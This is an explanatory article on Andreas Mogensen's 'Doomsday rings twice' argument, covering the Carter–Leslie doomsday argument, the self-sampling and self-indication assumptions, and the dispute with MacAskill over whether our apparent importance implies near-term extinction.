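# "Doomsday Rings Twice": Andreas Mogensen's argument from our importance to near-term extinction

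## The claim that we live at a decisive time, and the original doomsday argument

In *Doomsday rings twice* (2019), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that if we seem to be among the most important people who will ever live, this is evidence that humanity will die out within the next few centuries. The evidence loses its force if we give up most of our confidence that we can affect the long-run future, and Mogensen tentatively favours this response.

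Mogensen's argument descends from the older doomsday argument, which reaches a similar conclusion from our early place in the order of human births. He thinks the older argument fails and his own avoids its flaw.

The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, released the paper in September 2019 as its Working Paper 1-2019. It seems to have remained a working paper, as the institute lists no journal or revised version for it. The institute does mark Mogensen (2022), *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, as published in the journal *Analysis*. That paper, a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, does not cite the earlier one.

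### The time of perils

In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan described a history that might repeat itself on many planets. Life forms, intelligence evolves, and a species discovers science, which gives it the power to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations limit how they use that power and survive what Sagan called the time of perils, while others perish. On Mogensen's reading, we are the first species on Earth able to destroy itself and also the first able to protect itself permanently by spreading to other planets. The ability to spread is the reason to expect the danger to pass. The philosopher John Leslie thought the period of grave danger would last about the next century and a half, and that if humanity survived it, we would have an excellent chance of lasting many millennia more.

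The moral philosopher Derek Parfit repeatedly claimed that we live at a decisive time, and MacAskill (2020) collects his remarks in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*. In 1984 Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he wrote that we live "during the hinge of history", and that if we act wisely humanity will survive its most dangerous and decisive period, after which our descendants could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk in Oxford he went further, saying that this may be the critical period in the history of the universe, because there now seem to be no other intelligent beings in the part of it we can observe. A galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years could therefore, he argued, begin only with us.

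MacAskill notes that in print Parfit asserts all this without arguing for it. The only argument he finds, in the talk, is that a species living on one planet is much more vulnerable to dangers such as a very large asteroid than a species living on several. This is a reason to think the risk will fall once people settle other planets, but it does little to show that the risk is unusually high now, since asteroids threatened our ancestors just as much. To support the claim that it is, believers in a time of perils point to nuclear weapons and to the pathogens that synthetic biology may soon make possible.

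High risk alone would not make our time decisive. As MacAskill points out, if the risk will be even higher in some later century, that century may matter more than ours. If the risk stays high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect. And if nobody can do anything about the risk, the time of perils has no bearing on what we should do.

Suppose, though, that the risk is high now, that it will drop to almost nothing if we survive, and that people alive today can shift the odds. (Mogensen calls the first two claims together the hinge of history hypothesis; MacAskill uses the phrase for something different.) Then an ordinary person who campaigns for nuclear disarmament, or spreads awareness of the risks from synthetic biology, has some small chance of deciding whether humanity has an enormous future. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, based on conservative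 assumptions about future population, that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much, in expectation, as a million human lives. People in earlier centuries may also have influenced our prospects by shaping later technologies and institutions, but they could not do so reliably because they could not foresee the effects. Much less will depend on what people do after the danger has passed.

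These sums carry the most weight with people who accept longtermism, the view that what we should do depends mostly on our effects on the far future.

### Reasoning from one's own position

Should we believe that we hold such a position? The evidence here is partly about ourselves, and philosophers have special rules for it.

Under Bostrom's self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers in your reference class, the set of observers you count yourself as belonging to. If the class has n members and m of them have some property, your credence that you have it, before you look at any other evidence, should be m/n. In Mogensen's 2022 reply, the example is a party guest who learns that the host secretly admires 4 of the 20 people present. If the guest knows nothing else relevant, they should be 20% confident of being one of the four. In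 MacAskill's example, if you live in Scotland, your prior probability of being among the 100 funniest people there is 100 in 5.4 million. SSA only fixes how confident to be when all you know about a property is how common it is, so it doesn't require you to believe that a lottery actually handed out lives.

The choice of reference class can change the answer. Suppose a runner knows that a tenth of the entrants in a marathon will finish within three and a half hours, and that half of the club runners will. She should put her chances at 10% if she counts herself simply as an entrant, but at 50% if she counts herself as a club runner. She can use past races to decide which comparison to trust. It is much less clear how we could decide whether the class of observers should include our remote ancestors, or whatever our descendants evolve into.

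Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you give a hypothesis more prior credence in proportion to the number of observers who exist if it is true. Suppose a company tosses a coin to decide whether to post free samples to 10 households in your town or to 1,000, and you receive one. You should now think it a hundred times likelier that the company posted 1,000 than that it posted 10. Under SIA, your existence likewise favours hypotheses on which many observers exist. Mogensen explains the intuition behind SIA by saying that if we had reason to think we were the only conscious minds that would ever exist, we would think ourselves very lucky. The comparison with the samples is imperfect, since a household that receives nothing is still there to notice, whereas nobody can notice not existing.

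The rest is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in its odds form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is. Riley Harris illustrates this in *Summary*, the institute's plain-language account of Mogensen's paper, with two people holding hands. Friends sometimes hold hands, but couples do it more, so seeing two people do it should make you more confident that they are a couple. With invented numbers, suppose that one in ten pairs walking through a park is a couple, so the odds are 1 to 9, and that couples are 27 times as likely as other pairs to hold hands. If you see a pair holding hands, the odds become 27 to 9, and you should be 75% confident that they are a couple.

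### The Carter–Leslie argument

Suppose a raffle drum holds either 10 tickets or 10,000, numbered from 1 upwards, and you draw number 6. The chance of drawing that ticket was 1 in 10 from the small set and 1 in 10,000 from the large one, so the draw favours the small set by a factor of 1,000. The doomsday argument treats your birth rank, your place in the order of all human births, as a ticket of this kind. Robert Northcott uses a similar example, a ball drawn from an urn, in *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*.

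Mogensen illustrates the argument with two toy hypotheses. There will only ever be 100 billion humans on the short-future hypothesis, H1, and 100 trillion on the long-future hypothesis, H2. Your birth rank is roughly 60 billion, which he treats as exact. By SSA, the probability of having that rank is 1 in 100 billion if H1 is true and 1 in 100 trillion if H2 is true, so the likelihood ratio of H2 to H1 is 0.001.

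Suppose you start out an optimist. Having weighed everything you know about wars, diseases and the rest, you are 95% confident of the long future and 5% confident of the short one, which is odds of 19 to 1. Then:

Pr(H2 | rank) / Pr(H1 | rank) = 19 × 0.001 = 0.019

Your credence in the long future falls to about 1.9%, and your credence in near-term extinction rises from 5% to about 98%. Just to end up undecided, you would have to start with odds of 1,000 to 1 on the long future, or about 99.9% confidence. Northcott observes that, on likely population trends, a final total of 100 billion would put the end only a couple of centuries away.

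The 5% already reflects whatever you know about the dangers, and only your birth rank changes that estimate. Your exact rank doesn't matter much, because every rank within the first 100 billion gives the same ratio.

Harris thinks 60 billion births is probably too low, and Mogensen's 2022 reply gives at least 100 billion as a conservative count of the people who have lived so far, which would already reach the short-future total. Raising that total to 200 billion solves this and lowers the final credence in extinction only to about 96%. In reality, we are also uncertain among far more than two possible totals, but credence still shifts from larger totals to smaller ones.

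The astrophysicist Brandon Carter was the first to give the argument, though he never published on doomsday as such. According to *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, Leslie, who did most to develop it in print, at first worked "only from rumours" of Carter's version. J. Richard Gott, another astrophysicist, published a different version in 1993. Gott assumes that there is nothing special about the moment at which you observe a thing. There is then a 95% probability that you are seeing it in the middle 95% of its existence, in which case its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. With 60 billion people born so far, that means between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion births still to come. Gott's rule is seriously flawed because it ignores prior odds. It gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday between 15 months and 1,950 years to live. Leslie's version, which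 Mogensen uses, starts from the probabilities that other evidence supports and then shifts them.

### Why few people accept it

Mogensen says that very few people are persuaded by the argument, though they disagree about what is wrong with it. One complaint is that it draws too large a conclusion from too little evidence, and the size of the shift in credence does depend on what kind of uncertainty the prior odds express. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* reconstructs the reasoning from Carter's published work, using totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion people and even prior odds. The simple calculation would raise the credence in early extinction from 50% to 99.9%. In the reconstruction, you begin unsure what share of species like ours die early, and your birth rank is evidence about that share. Early ranks are common only if nearly all such species die early, because a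 long-lived species contains a thousand times as many people as a short-lived one. If you first spread your credence evenly over every possible share, you end at about 86%. If your initial guesses clustered around one half, you end nearer 66%, and if they clustered at the extremes, you can reach 97%. If you were certain that the share was exactly one half, you would stay at 50%.

Northcott's objection presses on the same spot. He imagines that astronomers find an asteroid due in a few days, with a well-measured 50% chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone. It would be absurd to correct their figure by counting births. In a sharper variant a single quantum event, with a chance that physical law fixes at one half, decides whether the Earth survives, and here anyone who lets the doomsday argument move them is contradicting the physics. (Northcott thinks the correction would be downwards,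 since the argument leads us to expect much more than a few days. On the calculation above it would go upwards, because an immediate end gives the smallest total of all. It is hard to accept in either direction.)

The simple version of the argument has no good answer to the quantum case, but the version rebuilt from Carter does, because it leaves a chance that is already known unchanged. Nobody knows humanity's chance of surviving the next few centuries in anything like the way we know a quantum chance, so the case does not refute the argument when it is applied to human survival. Northcott accepts that the argument can be of interest only where the ordinary estimates are uncertain.

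Bostrom objects instead that the argument needs strong assumptions about who belongs in the reference class, which make its conclusion too fragile. Mogensen is not persuaded, because every inference from frequencies requires a choice of reference class, and few people would give up all such inferences. He takes more seriously the reply that SIA, by favouring large populations at the outset, exactly cancels the shift towards extinction. His own diagnosis of the doomsday argument develops from that reply, and he thinks this diagnosis does not weaken the evidence of our importance.

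## The argument from importance, and which premises could be given up

Mogensen calls his new argument Doomsday Redux. It starts from the presumption that we are not among the most important people who will ever live. He thinks only a narcissist would believe otherwise without strong evidence, though he does not claim the core intuition as his own. If we live in the time of perils, we do seem to have strong evidence that we are that important, because we can affect whether humanity gets an enormous future and hardly anyone else ever could.

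Our importance is more surprising the more people there will ever be. The people of the time of perils make up a tiny fraction of everyone who ever lives if humanity lasts for a very long time, but a sizeable share if it dies out soon. In the first case, you would have to be extraordinarily lucky to be one of them. Because our importance is less surprising if humanity dies out soon, it is evidence for near-term extinction.

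### What importance means

Mogensen measures importance by what a person could do. Take one act open to the person and list its possible consequences. For each consequence, work out how much better or worse the whole of human history would be than if the person had made no difference to events, and record only the size of the change. Weight each figure by the probability, on the person's own evidence, that the act would have that consequence, and add up the results. Then repeat this for every other act open to the person. The largest total is the person's importance:

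importance = the maximum, over acts a, of Σ Pr(c | a) × |V(c) − V₀|

Here c runs over the possible consequences, V(c) is the value of history if c comes about, and V₀ is its value if the person makes no difference.

Suppose an engineer notices a faulty seal in a laboratory that stores a dangerous virus. Reporting it has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe in which a trillion future lives would be lost. The expected difference is a million lives, and that is her importance if nothing else she could do would matter more. She has this importance even if she stays silent and the catastrophe happens, or if she reports the seal and it would have held anyway. MacAskill's concept of influentialness has the same feature. On his account, someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would do and could have talked him out of politics, but chose not to, was highly influential.

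The argument works only if people can be important without saving humanity. If only people who saved humanity were important, a history that ended early would contain no important people, and our importance would prove that the future is long. But the power to change humanity's odds of survival is enough to make people important, so those who live in the time of perils are important whether or not humanity survives it.

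Good and bad outcomes do not cancel under this definition. An act that is as likely to save a thousand lives as to end a thousand has an expected benefit of zero, but it adds a thousand to the agent's score. People can therefore be very important even if they have no idea whether their efforts will help or harm. Mogensen later said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that it is "quite unclear" what it means for a time or a person to be important.

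### The calculation

Call G the property of being at least as important as we are. Mogensen assumes that 10 billion people will live during the time of perils, that all of them have G, and that nobody else ever does. With the same two hypotheses as before, 100 billion humans ever (H1) or 100 trillion (H2), SSA gives:

Pr(G | H1) = 10 billion / 100 billion = 10%

Pr(G | H2) = 10 billion / 100 trillion = 0.01%

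The likelihood ratio of H2 to H1 is 0.001, the same as for birth rank, so the rest of the calculation is also the same. The optimist's credence in near-term extinction rises from 5% to 98.1%. Harris expresses the result as a count of possibilities, with 1 in 20 ending in extinction at first and 1,000 in 1,019 afterwards.

The 10 billion figure is inconsistent with the others, but this doesn't affect the result because it cancels out of the ratio. If 60 billion people have lived so far and the short-future total is 100 billion, another 40 billion must live before the end, all of them in the time of perils. Using 40 billion instead gives shares of 40% and 0.04%, which have the same ratio. The argument also doesn't require everyone alive to be important. As MacAskill points out, a farmer in the rural Central African Republic has no access to the opportunities that might make our time special.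 If only 100 million people have such access, the shares are 0.1% and 0.0001%, and anyone in that group should still raise their credence in a short future to 98.1%.

The result depends a little more on the totals. Raising the short-future total to 200 billion lowers the result to about 96%, as it does for birth rank, but doubling both totals does not change it.

The argument's key assumption is that the same number of people have G on both hypotheses. The table shows what happens if a long future would instead contain later people who are as important as we are. It keeps the number of important people in the short future at 10 billion and varies the number in the long one.

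| People with G if the future is long | Share of all humans | Final credence in near-term extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.01% | 98% |
| 100 billion | 0.1% | 84% |
| 1 trillion | 1% | 34% |
| 10 trillion | 10% | 5% |

The argument loses all its force only if people of our importance are as common in a long history as in a short one. Even if later people of our importance outnumbered us by 99 to 1, credence in near-term extinction would rise from 5% to 34%. Discovering that our ancestors were as important as we are would not weaken the argument, because they existed whether history is long or short. To weaken it, the other people of our importance must be people who will live only if the future is long.

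### Who belongs in the comparison

The reference class for these shares is every human being, past and future. If we exclude everyone who lived before the time of perils, all members have G on the short-future hypothesis but only about 0.01% do on the long-future hypothesis, so credence in extinction rises to 99.8%. If we instead exclude everyone who would live after the time of perils, the share is 10% on both hypotheses and credence stays at 5%.

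Bostrom objects that the original doomsday argument depends on choices like these. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), he imagines someone who is 25% confident that humanity will end before 2100, and who is sure that people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will last exactly as long as the species. This person could reason as a random human being or as a random human being who knows about Crick and Watson. Both classes would end on the same day, but they yield different probabilities for its date. Leslie thought that we could pick whichever class suits our question, provided that we adjust our prior probabilities to match. Bostrom answers that we can't adjust the priors this way, because they have to reflect the ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and so on.

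He turns this into a general test in the book's final chapter, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*. Reasoning from one's own position is scientifically solid to the extent that it gives the same answer for every reference class a reasonable person might use. The doomsday argument does badly on this test because it works only if our reference class includes the people of the far future, whose concerns may be quite unlike ours and whose minds may not even run on brains. Doomsday Redux also depends on including those people.

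Mogensen supports his reply, that all reasoning from frequencies shares the problem, with a puzzle about classification. Every emerald examined so far has been green. It has also been "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The record fits both descriptions, but if emeralds are grue, the first one examined after that date will be blue. To predict its colour, we must decide that "green" is the right way to classify emeralds, and that decision is notoriously hard to justify. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the difficulty affect all the main interpretations of probability, including those that do not define it by frequencies. Mogensen says that his reply does not refute Bostrom, and offers it only as his reason for moving on.

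Much of the objection still stands. Bostrom grants that ordinary science rests on assumptions that the data cannot supply. Even the belief that the moon is smaller than the Earth follows from our observations only if we start with reasonable priors. But no reasonable person starts with priors that make the moon larger, or expects emeralds to be blue, whereas reasonable people can doubt that they belong in the same reference class as the inhabitants of a distant, technologically altered future. To answer the objection, Mogensen would have to show that excluding those people is as unreasonable as expecting blue emeralds.

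The room for doubt depends on what sort of future we have in mind. Bostrom concedes that the doomsday argument is more persuasive against a future full of people very like us than against one in which humanity survives in some form. If we hope for a galaxy of recognisable human beings, it is harder to exclude them from the reference class.

Even with the inclusive class, the total could stay small without extinction. Bostrom notes that the population might shrink and then last for a very long time, or that our descendants might change so much that they no longer belong in our class. Both possibilities also apply to Doomsday Redux, but its two toy hypotheses leave them out by equating a small total with an early end.

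### Could our importance be ordinary?

Assuming the inference is sound, Mogensen looks for another belief to give up, so that people like us would be about as common in a long history as in a short one.

Mogensen considers the possibility that the danger never passes, but he rejects this way out because it barely differs from the prediction it was meant to avoid. He thinks it plausible that the risk of existential catastrophe this century is around 15%, a figure he takes from a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. If the risk stays at that level, most people who ever live will face the same danger as we do. But the chance of surviving n centuries is then 0.85ⁿ, which is about 48% after 450 years and less than 1% after 3,000. At 10 billion births a century, humanity would need a million years to reach the long-future total, and the chance of lasting that long would be less than one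 in 10⁷⁰⁰.

Constant risk would also make us less important. At 15% a century, humanity can expect to survive about 5.7 more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk but none of the later risk would raise that to 6.7, an average gain of only one century. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, similarly finds across a range of models that pessimism about the level of risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it.

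A subtler suggestion is that the long, safe future ends with a second period of danger. The stars will stop shining after about 10¹⁴ years, and proton decay will make carbon-based life impossible after about 10⁴⁰ years. If enough people are alive when the risk rises again, the average person in history might face a risk close to our 15%, even though the risk was negligible for trillions of years in between.

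That would make our danger ordinary, but Doomsday Redux starts from our importance. The people of the last age may be unable to do anything about the death of the stars. Even if they can, Mogensen argues, they will almost certainly have many orders of magnitude fewer lives left to save than we do. So we would still be highly unusual, much more so than if humanity had died out early. He gives no estimate to support this, and the time spans alone suggest the opposite, since nearly all of the 10⁴⁰ years come after the last star has gone out. His claim depends on the reasonable guess that a universe without starlight could support few people.

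Mogensen leans towards the remaining possibility, that we can do almost nothing about the risk. The time of perils might be real and its outcome might matter enormously, but complex networks and sluggish institutions might keep anything you or I try from having much effect. He compares us to a herd of triceratops glimpsing the asteroid as it falls. In that case we are no more important than people in a safer age, and we can infer nothing from our position about how long humanity will last.

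Mogensen writes of significantly lowering our confidence that we can affect the long-run future, but avoiding his conclusion this way would take a larger drop than he suggests. Importance is an expected value, and the stakes are so large that even a slight chance of having a slight effect would make us very important. Suppose that 100 trillion lives are at stake and that your best effort would change the probability of extinction by one in a billion. The expected difference is 100,000 lives. If you become 99% sure that you can have no effect, it is still 1,000. For it to fall to ten lives, which someone in a safe age might match by ordinary good works, your expected effect on the probability has to fall to one in ten trillion. Being unsure whether your efforts do good or harm doesn't reduce your importance either, because harm counts towards importance too.

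Most people may have this little power, but it is hard to believe that a president with a nuclear arsenal does. If presidents are the exception, SSA oddly implies that a president should become almost certain of near-term extinction, while a citizen who knows all the same facts about the world, including how much power the president has, should not change their mind at all. Anyone who adopts Mogensen's response has to accept this difference or argue that presidents are nearly powerless too.

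Mogensen says he does not know whether we should accept the gloomy conclusion or give up the belief in our own influence. The choice depends partly on how confident we were initially that individuals can change the odds of extinction, and he does not quantify that confidence. He is also unsure whether reducing extinction risk would remain a high priority if we gave up the belief.

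## Why importance is supposed to count when birth rank does not

Few philosophers accept that our birth rank is evidence for near-term extinction, and the calculation from our importance uses the same numbers in the same way. Mogensen therefore has to explain why we should reject one argument and accept the other. His explanation builds on a popular SIA-based reply to the doomsday argument.

### How SIA cancels the doomsday argument

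The optimist starts with odds of 19 to 1 on the long future, which contains 1,000 times as many people as the short one. Under SIA, which favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers, the odds rise to 19,000 to 1. Learning that one's birth rank is 60 billion then multiplies them by 0.001, which brings them back to 19 to 1, and the optimist is once more 5% confident of near-term extinction. As Ken Olum points out in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, the two shifts cancel exactly. Mogensen adds that they cancel for any reference class, provided you use the same one for both steps.

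On this reply, birth rank is still evidence for extinction, but SIA outweighs it. The reply is also as much a problem for the new argument as for the old one, because our importance contributes the same factor of 0.001, which SIA would cancel too. To save Doomsday Redux, Mogensen has to show that something else has already cancelled SIA's factor of 1,000.

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, denies that SIA removes the threat. He treats humanity as one of many civilisations of unknown size. In an example like his, you draw a ball numbered 3 from a total of twenty. If all twenty came from one urn, numbered 1 to 20, only one ball has that number. If they came from five urns, each with balls numbered 1 to 4, five balls do. Drawing a 3 is therefore five times as likely with the small urns, and SIA does not offset this because the total number of balls is the same. For humanity, Simpson's formula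 implies an even chance that fewer people are still to be born than have already lived, and he puts the risk of global catastrophe at about 0.2% a year. But the result assumes a fixed total number of observers, so that smaller civilisations must be more numerous. If the number of civilisations is fixed instead, SIA favours larger ones by just enough to cancel the shift towards smaller ones.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

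In Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, and the evidence favours neither. The first theory implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies that it contains a trillion times as many. A cheap experiment would decide between them, but a philosopher tells the physicists not to bother, because SIA already makes the second theory a trillion times as likely as the first. She doesn't know her birth rank, so she can't use it to cancel the shift towards the second theory.

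The philosopher Darren Bradley thinks we may already be in her position. He points out in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry* (2007) that the universe branches at every measurement on the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, so it contains vastly more observers than on rival interpretations. Under SIA we should therefore be almost certain that Everett was right, even without any physical evidence. Bradley also objects to the reasoning behind SIA. If your existence is evidence that many people exist, then the fact that you are a possible person should be evidence that many people are possible, and this second update would undo the first. He recommends making neither update.

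Some defenders of SIA accept the philosopher's conclusion. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* compares her with someone who relies on SSA alone and hears that archaeologists have found traces of quadrillions of prehistoric humans. This person would have to tell the archaeologists that their data are wrong, since it would be too great a coincidence for us to come after so many others. The paper also points out that anyone who isn't certain of SIA should still want the physicists to run their experiment. Ćirković's earlier assessment, *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, found the arguments for SIA flawed or inconclusive.

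Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, agrees with Bostrom that the philosopher is being unreasonable but defends SIA. He thinks she has overlooked some evidence. A doomsday shift requires only a property that you know you have and that equally many people have on either hypothesis. Monton's example is being alone at 323 Main Street in Lexington, Kentucky, between 20:41 and 20:42 GMT on 9 April 2002. One person had this property, whether there will be 200 billion humans or 200 trillion. By SSA, Monton was 1,000 times as likely to be that person if the total is 200 billion, so a 5% credence in a short future rises to 98% without using birth rank.

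The philosopher can reason the same way from her own location, and her trillionfold confidence then disappears. According to Mogensen, she needs only the thought "I am here now", where "here now" refers to a place and moment she alone occupies.

This works only if someone would be there on either hypothesis. *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* discusses a case where that condition fails. Katja Grace had argued that if some obstacle keeps most planets from producing advanced civilisations, SIA favours an obstacle that still lies ahead of us, because more beings like us would then exist. The post at first objects that life on other planets is irrelevant because we know we are on Earth, but then withdraws the objection. Suppose that life arises on one planet in four if the obstacle comes early, and on all four if it comes late. The Earth is then four times as likely to have life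 if the obstacle comes late, and knowing that we live here does not cancel this. Mogensen's two hypotheses avoid this problem because the same people have been born so far on both.

Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, replies that Monton implicitly knows his birth rank and that his argument depends on this knowledge. If you know that someone would occupy your place whether humanity's future is short or long, you also know that you were born before anyone who will exist only if it is long. Mogensen agrees, but calls this a Pyrrhic victory for the doomsday argument, which Bradley was defending.

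### The screening-off proof

Monton's reply leaves a new problem. SIA raises the odds on a long future from 19:1 to 19,000:1, and "I am here now" lowers them to 19:1 again. If you then take account of your birth rank, they seem to fall to 0.019:1, and nothing cancels this second drop.

Mogensen answers that if one piece of evidence entails another, learning the second after the first changes nothing, which is a theorem of probability. Suppose you know that a witness, Madhav, reported that a mugger wore a blue jumper. It follows that he reported one of two things, a mugger in a blue jumper or a mugger who was a green elephant. If you knew only that he had made one of these two reports, you would have some reason to believe the mugger wore a blue jumper. Once you know which report he made, knowing that he made one of the two gives you no further reason to believe this.

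The proof then runs as follows:

1. You know that you are here now, and that exactly one person is here now on either hypothesis.
2. It follows that you were born before anyone who will exist only if the future is long. Call this property K.
3. Everyone has K if the future is short, but only 0.1% of people do if it is long. K therefore multiplies the odds on a long future by 0.001.
4. Your exact rank, 60 billion, entails K and also multiplies the odds by 0.001. Once you know K, your exact rank adds nothing.
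5. You have already taken account of your location, which entails K. Neither K nor your exact rank can move the odds again, and they stay at 19 to 1.

Mogensen concludes that birth rank is no evidence at all to someone who already knows that they are here now. This is a stronger claim than the usual appeal to SIA, in which birth rank is evidence but SIA outweighs it.

Birth rank can still matter to the presumptuous philosopher. She doesn't know whether the extra observers in the larger universe would live before her or after her. If she learns that her rank is what it would be if only the smaller universe's observers existed, she should become more confident that the universe is the smaller one.

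Bradley's dissertation contains a similar result, but he draws a different lesson from it. If you choose two possible totals that you already know to be larger than your birth rank, learning your exact rank cannot favour either. He concludes that defenders of the doomsday argument must choose their hypotheses and assign prior probabilities without considering birth rank. For example, if there might be one, two or three people and you are the second, you can't use your rank to rule out a total of one, share its probability between the other two, and then use your rank again to favour two over three.

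### Importance as new evidence

Mogensen thinks the proof does not carry over to importance. From "I am here now" you can infer that you were born before anyone who will exist only if the future is long, but not that you are more important than they would be. Your importance is therefore new evidence, and it lowers the odds of a long future from 19 to 0.019. SIA's factor of 1,000 can't restore them, because it already offsets the evidence of your location and can't be counted twice.

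Mogensen considers the objection that we infer our importance from our location, since we think we are important because we live in the time of perils. He replies that "here now" and "on Earth during the time of perils" can pick out the same place without conveying the same information. Someone who wakes with no memory knows that they are here now, but not that nuclear weapons exist. Even living in the time of perils doesn't guarantee importance, because we might be powerless. He allows that a more informative description of our location could screen off our importance.

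Mogensen also assumes that we notice being here now before we discover that we are important. If the order were reversed, importance would cancel SIA's weighting toward large populations, and "I am here now" would count as new evidence for extinction. He finds it hard to imagine how the reverse order could occur in practice. The final odds are 0.019 in either order, because he applies the full factor of 0.001 to both location and importance.

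There may not be two such factors. Suppose the raffle drum holds either 10 tickets or 10,000, one of them red. You draw number 6, which favours the small drum by a factor of 1,000, and the ticket is red. If number 6 is the red ticket in both drums, the colour adds no evidence. If the organisers chose the red ticket at random, number 6 had a 1 in 10 chance of being red in the small drum and a 1 in 10,000 chance in the large one, so the colour favours the small drum by another factor of 1,000. The colour therefore adds evidence only if the two hypotheses give different chances that this particular ticket would be red. It is not enough that the number 6 doesn't entail that the ticket is red, since that is true however the red ticket was chosen.

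### Where the important people would be

One objection to Mogensen, which nobody seems to have published, is that importance adds nothing to K. "I am here now" does not entail that you are important, but it does not entail that your birth rank is 60 billion either. Your exact rank adds nothing because it entails K and favours a short future no more strongly than K does. On Mogensen's stipulations, the same is true of importance. He assumes that the same 10 billion people in the time of perils are important on either hypothesis. All of them have K, and importance multiplies the odds by 0.001, exactly as K does. The proof therefore still works if importance replaces exact rank in step 4.

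To see what happens without that stipulation, call people early if they are among the first 100 billion. In a short future, 10% of them are among the 10 billion most important people ever. Let q be the chance that an early person is among the 10 billion most important if the future is long. Once SIA and your location have cancelled, the odds on a long future are:

19 × q / 0.1

| Share of the most important people who are early, if the future is long | q | Final credence in near-term extinction |
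|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (scattered evenly) | 0.0001 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.001 | 84% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 34% |
| Half | 0.05 | 10% |
| All | 0.1 | 5% |

Mogensen reaches 98% only if the important people in a long history are spread evenly through it. But he stipulates that they all live near the beginning, which leaves the optimist at 5%.

Mogensen's best defence is that we must learn, rather than assume from the start, that important people come early. The thought "I am here now" contains no information about weapons, pathogens or other planets. Someone who knew only that, and that they were early, might think that the most important people in a long history could live at any point in it. Discovering that they were one of those people would then be new information, and much more surprising if the future is long.

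This defence needs a very confident starting assumption. If you think there is a 10% chance that the important people of a long history all come early, and a 90% chance that they are scattered evenly, your average value for q is about 0.01 and you end up 34% confident of extinction. To reach even 50%, you would have to start out about 95% sure that they are scattered evenly. There are general reasons to doubt that they are. Earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse, and a species on one planet is easier to destroy than a species on thousands. Knowledge accumulates, which is a reason to expect later people to have more influence, but it hardly justifies 95% confidence in an even scatter.

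A case from *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* makes the defence even harder to accept. A machine will pick a number from 1 to 50 and destroy the world if it picks 47. If it picks any other number, humanity will probably have an enormous future. The paper uses the case against people who reject SIA, since they must expect 47. The case can be extended so that the people alive before the draw have slight power over the machine, which makes them the most important people in history. The odds of survival start at 49 to 1. On Mogensen's reasoning, these people should multiply those odds by 0.001 and become about 95% confident that the machine will pick 47, even if they accept SIA. If they know from the set-up that the important people come before the draw, q is 0.1 and their credence in 47 stays at 2%, which is surely right.

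### The surprise of being early

A similar dispute arose when MacAskill posted an early version of his chapter online in 2019. He argued that we are very unlikely to be among the most influential people in an enormous future population. Critics replied that most of this improbability comes from our being so early. Suppose there will be 10¹⁰⁰ people. A random person has a 10⁻⁸⁹ chance of being among the first 100 billion and a 10⁻⁹⁰ chance of being among the 10 billion most influential, so being influential is only ten times less likely than being early. If half of the most influential people come early, someone who knows that they are early has a 5% chance of being one of them, so they should not be astonished to find out that they are.

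It would still be astonishing to be early at all, and that seems to need an explanation. Some of the critics drew this conclusion themselves and suggested that the future may be short, or that we may live in a computer simulation of an early period and not really be early.

Whether our earliness is evidence for a short future depends on SIA. MacAskill accepts SIA and agrees with Mogensen that, after SIA cancels the doomsday argument, we can still ask whether we are among the most influential people ever. On this view, our earliness favours neither a short future nor a long one, and our importance favours a short one only if q is below 0.1. Someone who rejects SIA cannot cancel the original doomsday argument, so their birth rank already makes them 98% confident of near-term extinction. Learning that they are important should not make them more confident if the important people in a long history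 would all come early.

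## The dispute with MacAskill, and what follows for longtermism

Mogensen and MacAskill both start from the point that hardly anyone in a very long history can be among the most important people. If we expect a long history and also seem to be that important, one of these beliefs is probably wrong. Mogensen takes our importance as given and doubts that the future will be long. MacAskill instead considers a long future and questions whether we are so important. He cites Mogensen's paper in a footnote to his chapter.

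### Why MacAskill doubts our influence

MacAskill's version of the hinge of history hypothesis is that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He measures how influential a time is by the expected good someone can do at that time by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. This depends on knowledge as well as opportunity. If a hunter-gatherer could have shaped the whole human future but had no way of knowing it, they lived at what MacAskill calls a pivotal time but were not influential.

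Suppose that 100 trillion people are still to come and that "the very most influential" means the top million. SSA then gives a prior probability of 1 in 100 million that we are among them. To raise it to 1 in 10, we would need evidence about 10 million times as likely if we are that influential as if we are not. MacAskill points out that a randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05 gives a factor of about 3, and that statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. The case for our influence consists of informal arguments about the future, which few outside critics have examined in depth.

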